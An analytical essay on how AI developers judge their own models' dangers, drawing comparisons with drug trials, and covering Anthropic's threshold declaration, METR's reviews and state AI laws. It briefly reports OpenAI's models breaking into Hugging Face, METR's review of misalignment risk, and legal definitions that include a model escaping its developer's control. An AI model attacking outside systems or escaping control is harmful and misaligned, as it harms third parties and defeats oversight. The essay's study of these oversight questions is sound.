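Williams and Freund describe how the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that it had crossed a threshold, since crossing one could trigger very expensive safeguards or even a pause. When the evidence is ambiguous, a company can delay without lying simply by asking for one more test.

An example with invented figures shows how strong the incentive could be. Suppose a model has crossed the threshold and declaring it would cost the company $3 billion through a pause. If the company stays silent and outsiders find out, it loses $5 billion. It is better off declaring only when:

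chance of exposure × $5 billion > $3 billion

The chance of exposure must therefore be above 60 percent. If it starts at zero and rises by ten percentage points a month, a company that cares only about money will declare after six months. If declaring costs only $50 million in extra reports and reviews, the chance has to reach 1 percent, which takes about three days.

Removing the pause means the public would learn about the danger almost six months earlier, which is a good argument for removing it. The argument against removing the pause is that the company declares a model dangerous sooner only because the declaration no longer obliges it to do much. The public gets an early warning instead of a late pause. This is better only if governments or rivals act on the warning, and Anthropic itself observed that governments had been slow to act.

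Outside review could also weaken the incentive to delay while keeping the pause. If outside experts with full access had a 90 percent chance of immediately discovering that a model had crossed the threshold, staying silent would cost the company $4.5 billion on average, so it would do better to declare the crossing at once and accept the $3 billion pause. The late-declaration argument is therefore mainly a case against letting a company decide whether it has crossed its own threshold.

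Companies do not always behave like the one in the example. Anthropic says it applied the stronger safeguards when it was unsure about a threshold, and OpenAI gave its Astra model the stricter rating when the evidence was mixed. Both companies care about their reputations and employ people who worry about these risks. But a rule should still work when the company is less careful or under more financial pressure.

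### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave the new system its first serious test in May 2026, when it reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's first Risk Report. METR (2026) found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought a survey of how staff used the models was little evidence about the level of risk, because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such surveys. Anthropic's argument also left out the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before being able to automate it fully. METR noted that the report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see.

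Anthropic published its next Risk Report in August, covering its models as of mid-July. By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its main software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the public version of the report, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a lot, but put the speedup at less than twofold.

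The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the report's main indicators.

In October, METR published its assessment of another part of the report, on whether the models might act against their developers' wishes (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough, not because Anthropic had shown that its training and safeguards worked. The review was light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic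 could veto the review's publication or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. METR changed some wording in response to the company's comments, but none of its conclusions.

METR had much better access for its study of automated research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the study lasted eleven weeks and took the work of two to three full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. METR accepted no payment but used free access to Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

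On November 5 METR reported that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team was not unanimous, and the estimate is very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier rate. Scores on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

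METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic's staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Under the rough formula, a 12-fold speed-up makes overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, so the two findings are at least compatible.

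In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But it thought the August report had understated the acceleration, and that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its own threshold by mid-July. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

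The gap between the private and public versions resembles the one between the FDA's files and the medical journals, but is much smaller. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate but left out the doubt that mattered most, since the threshold was a doubling. No published document shows that Anthropic chose the wording for commercial reasons, so this is not evidence of the first grade, but it does resemble the behaviour that the late-declaration argument predicts.

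### What Anthropic redacted

Readers have to take much of METR's finding on trust. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose where a redaction mattered, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. It could not show the redacted evidence, some of which had several plausible interpretations.

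Anthropic said it had removed confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who oversees the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The company's reason is hard to dismiss, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could make the danger worse. But the information is also commercially valuable, so Anthropic would have wanted to keep it secret even if it were harmless. METR did not endorse the company's reasoning and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

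Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praised Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and accepted the redactions in exchange, though he would have preferred fewer. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones themselves.) He also endorsed a proposal that Congress subpoena the full report, which would let elected officials see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

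### The declaration of November 10

In early November, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report, argued on November 6 that Anthropic had already met it.

The published numbers don't settle whether Anthropic met the policy's threshold. The policy requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic's best sustained run before AI helped much, but METR compared later progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had an unusually slow stretch in that period, the later increase looks larger than it is. However, Anthropic only needed to expect a doubling, which made Cotra's case easier to make.

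On November 10, Anthropic declared in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the company's explanation that the decision rested on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

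The declaration came almost four months after the date by which METR thought a crossing was plausible, and five days after METR published its findings. This timing is consistent with outside scrutiny speeding up declarations. But Anthropic had warned investors before METR published, and a company can be sued for leaving important risks out of a share prospectus. The published evidence isn't enough to separate the effect of METR's report from that of securities law.

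Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason to declare that a model had crossed the threshold. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original filing as making automated AI research the core of the business plan and warning that the company will lose to its rivals without it. On this reading, Anthropic tells investors it needs the same ability that its policy treats as a danger. Once crossing the threshold no longer implies a pause, a declaration could reassure investors as well as alarm them.

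The declaration required fairly little of Anthropic. At this threshold, the company plans to keep full records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and safeguards more thoroughly, and complete ambitious security projects that it had already launched by April. It must also get an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model over the threshold. The declaration may not have triggered that duty, since Anthropic had just concluded that Mythos 5.2 was not over the threshold. Anthropic's two promises to delay both depend on its rivals. One applies if Anthropic has a clear lead, which was hard to claim with OpenAI's models so close. The other applies if Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can show that the risk is contained, and Anthropic admits in the policy that it will often lack the information to judge such conditions.

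Some critics thought the response far too weak. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reported that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, and its chair, Max Tegmark, condemned Anthropic for racing towards AI that can build itself. Better wording or earlier disclosure would not satisfy critics who think no developer should be building such a system. Anthropic still answers that if it stopped alone, less careful companies would take the lead.

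### A six-week delay

On November 30 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining (the long first stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks. Training would start in January, after work to improve security and alignment (making models behave as their developers intend). Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

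This is good evidence for the company's defence. Since April, Anthropic had stated explicitly in the policy that it could pause even when the policy did not require it, and it has now done so at some disadvantage to itself. Mowshowitz's conclusion from the October filing, that Anthropic would not slow down unless the whole industry did, was at least partly wrong.

The benefit to everyone else may be very small. In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a group that models AI progress, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continues during the six weeks, so Anthropic can keep finding improvements to use in the large run, and its competitors have not stopped. The estimate comes from a model and could be wrong, but five times the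 estimate would still be only about two weeks.

Anthropic can also use the time to improve its safeguards, a benefit that an estimate in days does not include. Outsiders will find it hard to judge whether six weeks is long enough, because the company itself chose the length of the delay and will decide when its safeguards are ready.

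## Outside checks: trial registers, payment disclosure, AI audits and laws

Governments and researchers have tried several outside checks on how companies judge their own products. In medicine, they set up public registers of trials, published what companies pay doctors, and gave regulators the power to reject drugs. Researchers have had time to study whether those measures worked. Similar laws and agreements for AI are newer, and some have not yet taken effect.

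### Registering a trial before its results come out

A 1997 US law created ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register in which researchers name a trial's primary outcome, so readers can check whether the published paper reports the same one. If Study 329 had been registered this way, its researchers could not easily have called a new definition of response the "primary outcome measure".

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, compared the results of unregistered and registered trials. Their sample was 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, a US government agency. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 was registered before publication, and 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. All 25 later trials were registered,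 and only two (8 percent) found a benefit. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 2,000 times.

This is probably because researchers could no longer choose their best result as the main one after the trial. Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other measure of heart health. If researchers had been able to present those measures as the main result, 12 to 14 of the 25 trials (48 to 56 percent) would have looked successful, which is close to the old rate.

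Kaplan and Irvin also ruled out some other explanations. The later trials did not test treatments against tougher alternatives, since 64 percent used a placebo, compared with 60 percent of the earlier ones. Companies also stayed involved. They helped pay for 23 of the 25 later trials or donated the drugs, which should have made favourable results more common.

Still, the comparison suggests that registration had an effect but doesn't prove it. None of the early trials were registered and all of the later ones were, so nobody can separate the register's effect from that of other changes around 2000. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which left less room for a new treatment to help, and the institute was becoming more involved in designing trials. Many of the later trials were also registered late. Eighteen of the 25 were first funded before 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin required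 only that a trial be registered before publication, not before it started.

A low success rate is also less surprising in very large trials. In *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, only 33 of 120 such trials significantly favoured the treatment on the primary outcome. All 55 heart trials had government funding, so they can't show how registration affects a trial that a drug company designs and pays for alone.

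Turner's 2022 update also found that journals reported failed antidepressant trials more accurately than before. But a register only helps if somebody compares its entries with the published papers. In *COMPare* (2019), Ben Goldacre and colleagues did this for 67 trials in five leading medical journals and found discrepancies serious enough for a letter of correction in 58. The journals published 23 of the letters.

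### Publishing what companies pay doctors

Congress passed the Physician Payments Sunshine Act in 2010. It requires companies whose drugs or devices are covered by public health insurance to report what they give to doctors and teaching hospitals, including consulting fees, research money, travel and most meals. Since 2014 the government has published the reports in Open Payments, the database that researchers used to count payments to the DSM-5-TR panels.

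The law doesn't ban payments. Its supporters hoped that publicity would make doctors more careful and that patients would look up their own doctors. The effect on payments seems to have been small. *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) compared payments for diabetes drugs in states that already had disclosure laws with payments in other states. It found that national disclosure reduced monthly payments by about 2 percent on average, though payments rose for 14 percent of doctor-drug pairs.

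Studies of earlier state disclosure laws found different effects on prescribing. In 2012 Genevieve Pham-Kanter and colleagues found that the laws in Maine and West Virginia made little or no difference to whether doctors switched patients from branded drugs to generics. Guo's team found a larger effect in Massachusetts, where prescriptions for antidepressants, antipsychotics and cholesterol drugs fell compared with those in counties just across the state border. However, Massachusetts restricted gifts to doctors at the same time, so disclosure may not explain the whole difference.

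Most patients don't use the payment data. In a national survey that Pham-Kanter and colleagues published in 2017, about 65 percent of respondents had recently seen a doctor who took industry money, but only 5 percent knew whether their own doctor had.

Disclosure can make biased advice worse. In a 2005 experiment, Daylian Cain and two colleagues asked people to estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from an adviser who earned more if the estimate was too high. Advisers who had to disclose this incentive exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. Estimating the value of coins is very different from practising medicine, but the result is a good reason not to assume that disclosure solves the problem. Open Payments has been most useful to researchers and journalists, who can now count financial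 ties that earlier teams had to piece together from footnotes.

### Regulators that live on company fees

Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA a fee with most new drug applications, and in return the agency has promised to meet deadlines. According to *From FDA to MHRA*, a 2022 BMJ investigation by Maryanne Demasi, fees pay for about 65 percent of the FDA's work on human drugs and 89 percent of the European Medicines Agency's budget. Congress renews the American fees every five years, after the FDA has negotiated its targets with the industry, and the agency's dependence on these talks gives it a reason to keep companies satisfied.

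The best-known evidence of harm from the deadlines comes from *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008), which found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than other drugs to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but the researchers stood by their main conclusion. Difficult drugs may also take longer to review and so be approved closer to the deadline, which would produce part of the pattern even if reviewers didn't rush.

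Defenders of the fees reply that they paid for more reviewers, which got useful drugs to patients sooner. In 2008 Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster reviews had saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. Both figures depend on many assumptions, but the estimate of years saved would have to be far too high for the losses to outweigh the gains.

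How the fee works matters more than its size. A drug company pays the FDA whether or not the agency approves its drug, and the company can't take the application to a more lenient American agency. The FDA was already collecting these fees when it required a boxed warning on every antidepressant in 2004. An auditor who needs the client to renew a contract is in a much weaker position than the FDA.

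### California's definition of a catastrophe

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier models", trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. OpenAI borrowed the law's numbers for its second framework, but the full definition has more parts. As reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

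1. It gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
2. It carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or acts in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
3. It escapes the control of its developer or user.

If a chatbot contributed to the suicides of 60 users in 60 separate conversations, no single incident would reach the threshold. Read literally, the second item also excludes a cyberattack in which a criminal closely directs the model, though many people would expect the first big AI attack to happen that way.

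Another exclusion is better designed than the marginal risk clauses of OpenAI and Anthropic. A developer need not count the risk from information that people can already find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model. A careless rival therefore can't lower the standard for other developers by releasing a model that provides dangerous information.

California law defines what counts as a catastrophe but lets each developer set the capability thresholds for its own models. The developer must publish its framework, follow it, and explain any important change within 30 days. It must describe how it uses outside evaluators, but it doesn't have to hire one. It must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, though it may remove trade secrets if it describes what kind of material it removed and why. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives confidential summaries about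 models that the developer uses internally.

The law does not stop a release if an assessment goes badly. The state can penalise developers for breaking their own frameworks or misleading the public, but not for false statements made reasonably and in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million, which OpenAI takes in about every ten minutes at a revenue of $50 billion a year.

In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend this approach as a way to gather evidence. They argue that regulating too early could entrench bad rules, while waiting could leave people exposed. California therefore trusts companies to design their own risk management and gives public bodies some means to verify the companies' claims. Companies already have that trust, but the report acknowledges that the state still has to strengthen its system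 for evaluating models and ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's definition of catastrophic risk and requires the same kind of framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. As under California's law, developers set their own thresholds and choose any outside evaluators.

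But New York will have a stronger supervisor. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that can write further rules. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* explains that large developers will also share the cost of administering the state's disclosure rules. This charge is useful in the same way as the FDA's fees, because a developer owes its share regardless of how the office judges its models.

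An Illinois law signed in July 2026 is the first in any state to require large frontier developers to undergo an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). How much the audits reveal will depend on how they are set up. If developers hire and pay the auditors, as companies do for audits of their accounts, an auditor known to be strict may lose business. An auditor who sees only the developer's summaries can confirm that the paperwork is complete but not that the tests were sound. And if the auditor checks only whether the developer followed its own framework, a developer with a weak framework can get a clean report.

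### Auditors under the White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes his AI business, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the company's board.

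The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump also plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The board could add outside scrutiny if its members have access and authority.

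The companies set their first deadlines on December 3, promising to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by December 31, and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. So they may choose their auditors a month before they have to settle the standards the auditors will measure them against. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies only "aim" to hold the first board meeting on compliance by the end of January.

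The table compares who controls each step. It includes the FDA because drug approval is the strictest of medicine's checks.

| | Who defines the danger or benefit | Who picks and pays the examiner | Who sees the raw evidence | What follows a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State defines catastrophe, developer sets thresholds | Developer, if it uses one | Developer; the state gets summaries | No automatic halt; fines for breaking the rules |
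| New York's RAISE Act | The same | Developer, if it uses one; developers help fund the state office | Developer; the state gets reports | No automatic halt; fines for breaking the rules |
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company, and the auditor as far as the company allows | The board committee is supposed to see that the company fixes it |
| FDA drug approval | FDA, with help from the DSM in psychiatry | FDA staff; fees and taxes pay | FDA and sponsor | The company can't sell the drug for that use |

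The accord's structure is familiar from accounting, and it is better than no audit. A company may also find it embarrassing to dismiss an auditor who warned of a problem. But the accord doesn't require the companies to publish the auditors' findings, so the public might never learn of the warning.

### What opponents removed from the state laws

The best record of lobbying comes from California. In 2024, its governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, after OpenAI, Google and Meta publicly opposed it. SB 53 was narrower from the start, but legislators still weakened it considerably. An earlier analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, describes a requirement for annual outside audits from 2030, which would give the young auditing industry time to grow. By September 2025 the requirement was gone. In the committee's later analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025),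 staff wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the changes.

Legislators merged "dangerous capabilities" into the narrower "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. They raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and made risk assessments of internally used models confidential.

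The bill's opponents at that stage were mostly business and technology associations, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless legislators amended it. This official record is better evidence of influence than suggestive timing, but it falls short of the first grade because it does not link particular changes to particular opponents and contains no internal company documents. Some changes may also have improved the bill, since a small company with one large model and little money would have struggled with the original duties.

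Anthropic supported SB 53, which shows that developers don't all want the same law. Anthropic may have believed in the bill, but it also already published a framework of the kind the law requires, so the law created more new work for less careful rivals than for Anthropic.

New York's law changed in the same direction. In December 2025, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it if legislators brought it closer to California's, Davis Polk reported. Fisher Phillips called the final law narrower and less punitive than the version passed that June. According to JD Supra, the maximum fines were to fall from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. Those reports don't document who asked for the cuts, so the evidence of industry influence is weaker in New York than in California.

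### Proposals from the industry

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the idea to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises American stockbrokers.

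FINRA is a useful model for an AI body only if all of its main features are copied. Brokerage firms fund FINRA and help govern it, but they have to be members, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A voluntary AI body funded by developers, without those powers or that oversight, would let developers jointly set the tests and the pass marks. That would at least stop each developer from choosing the test that best suits its own model, but would not stop them all from agreeing on an easy one.

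OpenAI also backed the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress that would place outside evaluators inside AI companies. The bill had not become law by early December. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted evaluators to have access similar to that of employees. Musk proposed that leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release.

The advantage of Musk's idea over the others is that a rival has a strong reason to look hard for faults. For antipsychotic trials, Heres and colleagues similarly proposed asking a rival drug's maker to recommend its dose. But a competitor could learn secrets or exaggerate what it found, and two companies that expect to test each other every few months could learn to be lenient.

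Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her examples included shared ways of measuring, channels for reporting failed tests and a duty to fix the faults found.

On November 30 OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold before going on (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). The first check would assess how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI argued that a company that holds back alone falls behind its competitors, and said it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, which had put it at a competitive disadvantage.

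The reasoning is sound, and it addresses the objection Anthropic gave for dropping its implied pause. If every leading developer has to stop at the same point, none of them falls behind the others by stopping. But OpenAI did not specify where the first threshold would be or what evidence would pass the monitoring check. The proposal also needs someone outside the companies who can require a pause.

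OpenAI suggests perplexity as one measure for locating a threshold. The better a model predicts text, the lower its perplexity. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely next words or word fragments. The measure is precise, but the score depends on the text and on how the software divides it into fragments, and it falls if the model saw the text in training. Developers would have to agree on how to handle all three factors before they could compare one model with another.

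### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators depend on employees who explain what the company's records mean. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and called this a breach of trust. It denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

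The researchers accused OpenAI of putting corporate interests before safety. Korbak wrote that the reason he heard for his dismissal was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate its models' attack on Hugging Face. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems could still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's oversight groups, the researchers said he had removed sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that OpenAI's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement.

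Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the policies allowed. A company has a legitimate reason to protect secrets, even from an evaluator it invited, and it may be unable to describe a leak without making it worse. But OpenAI's explanation is too general to reassure employees deciding how frank to be with the next evaluator. Even if the dismissals were justified, they could make employees less frank.

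The law gives such employees limited help. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists whom a safety employee may inform under SB 53's whistleblower protections: the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include private evaluators such as METR.

### When a developer gains from sounding the alarm

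Developers can profit from overstating danger as well as from understating it. A frightening ability may still be one that customers want, and strict rules can hurt competitors more than the company that asks for them.

Stokel-Walker raised this suspicion in November in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (2026), noting that large American developers were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were reducing their commercial advantage. This is suggestive timing, which is evidence of the fourth grade. Amodei and others were warning about AI years before Chinese models became serious competitors, which counts against the idea that competition produced the warnings, though competition may affect which rules they ask for.

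Whether a rule helps large developers depends on what it requires. SB 53 gives them little advantage over small rivals, because it exempts developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of its duties. A rule that required every developer to monitor its users would give them much more, because the maker of an open-weight model can't see what people do with their copies. Such a rule might still be justified, since the lack of monitoring also makes a dangerous open-weight model hard to control.

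The suspicion that a safety warning is advertising is easier to test, because outsiders can compare the warning with what the model does. In April 2026 Anthropic, citing a leap in hacking ability, limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) and found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

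So Anthropic did not invent the danger, though seven months is less dramatic than "a leap" may suggest. An attacker who already knows of a flaw can use the new ability at once, but someone searching well-tested software for unknown flaws may gain less. Anthropic held much of the evidence, and few outsiders could use the model to check it. Restricting access may be sensible, but it makes a developer's most alarming claims the hardest to verify. In June Anthropic put a model of the same class on general sale, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

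The restriction cost Anthropic some sales for two months and probably brought it a lot of attention. As with SmithKline Beecham's campaign on social anxiety, the seller's motive is a reason to check the number but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### Remedies for products that change every few months

Paroxetine is the same molecule today as it was in the 1990s, so a good trial of it stays useful for decades. But AI companies replace their models within months. OpenAI's leading model was GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An evaluation as long as METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic could start the day a model is released and end around the time the next one comes out. Annual audits like those in Illinois will therefore work better for examining how a company tests and secures its models than for approving a particular model.

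Registration transfers well to AI testing because it takes little time. Before testing a model, a developer could record the test setup, the number of trials and the pass mark. If the plan contains secrets, the developer could publish only a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the plan. Any change to the plan would change the code. The developer would release the plan with the results, and anyone could recompute the code to confirm that it matches the published one. OpenAI could have recorded its pass mark for Astra's safeguards in this way.

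A developer could cheat by recording twenty test plans and revealing only the one that its model passed. To prevent this, a register would have to number the plans and require the developer to reveal them all. It would also need someone with the time to compare plans with results, as Ben Goldacre has done for clinical trials, and a way to enforce corrections.

Payment disclosure would need few changes, because the ties between people and companies outlast any one model. A database like Open Payments could have shown the mathematicians who wrote FrontierMath that OpenAI was paying for it. It should also cover free computing power and model access, which evaluators may value more than fees. Job moves would be harder to record. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that one author of their report has since joined Anthropic, one adviser has joined OpenAI, and another author now works for the Californian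 office that receives developers' safety reports. These moves don't show that the report is biased, but a record of payments alone would have missed them.

Fees can carry over to AI too, if a public body collects them from every developer and assigns the examiners itself. The accord's auditors could then run the same tests without having to please the company they test. The FDA's long wait before approval does not carry over easily, because an AI model would be obsolete by the end of a two-year review. A regulator could still have the power to stop a release when a short test goes badly, or to withdraw a model later.

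Incident reports may suit AI best, because they come from real use and don't require anyone to predict which test will matter. Drug companies have 15 days to report a serious and unexpected side effect, even if nobody has shown that the drug caused it. California also gives AI developers 15 days, but an incident must be much more serious to count. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July without killing or injuring anyone, so a similar attack would probably not have to be reported.
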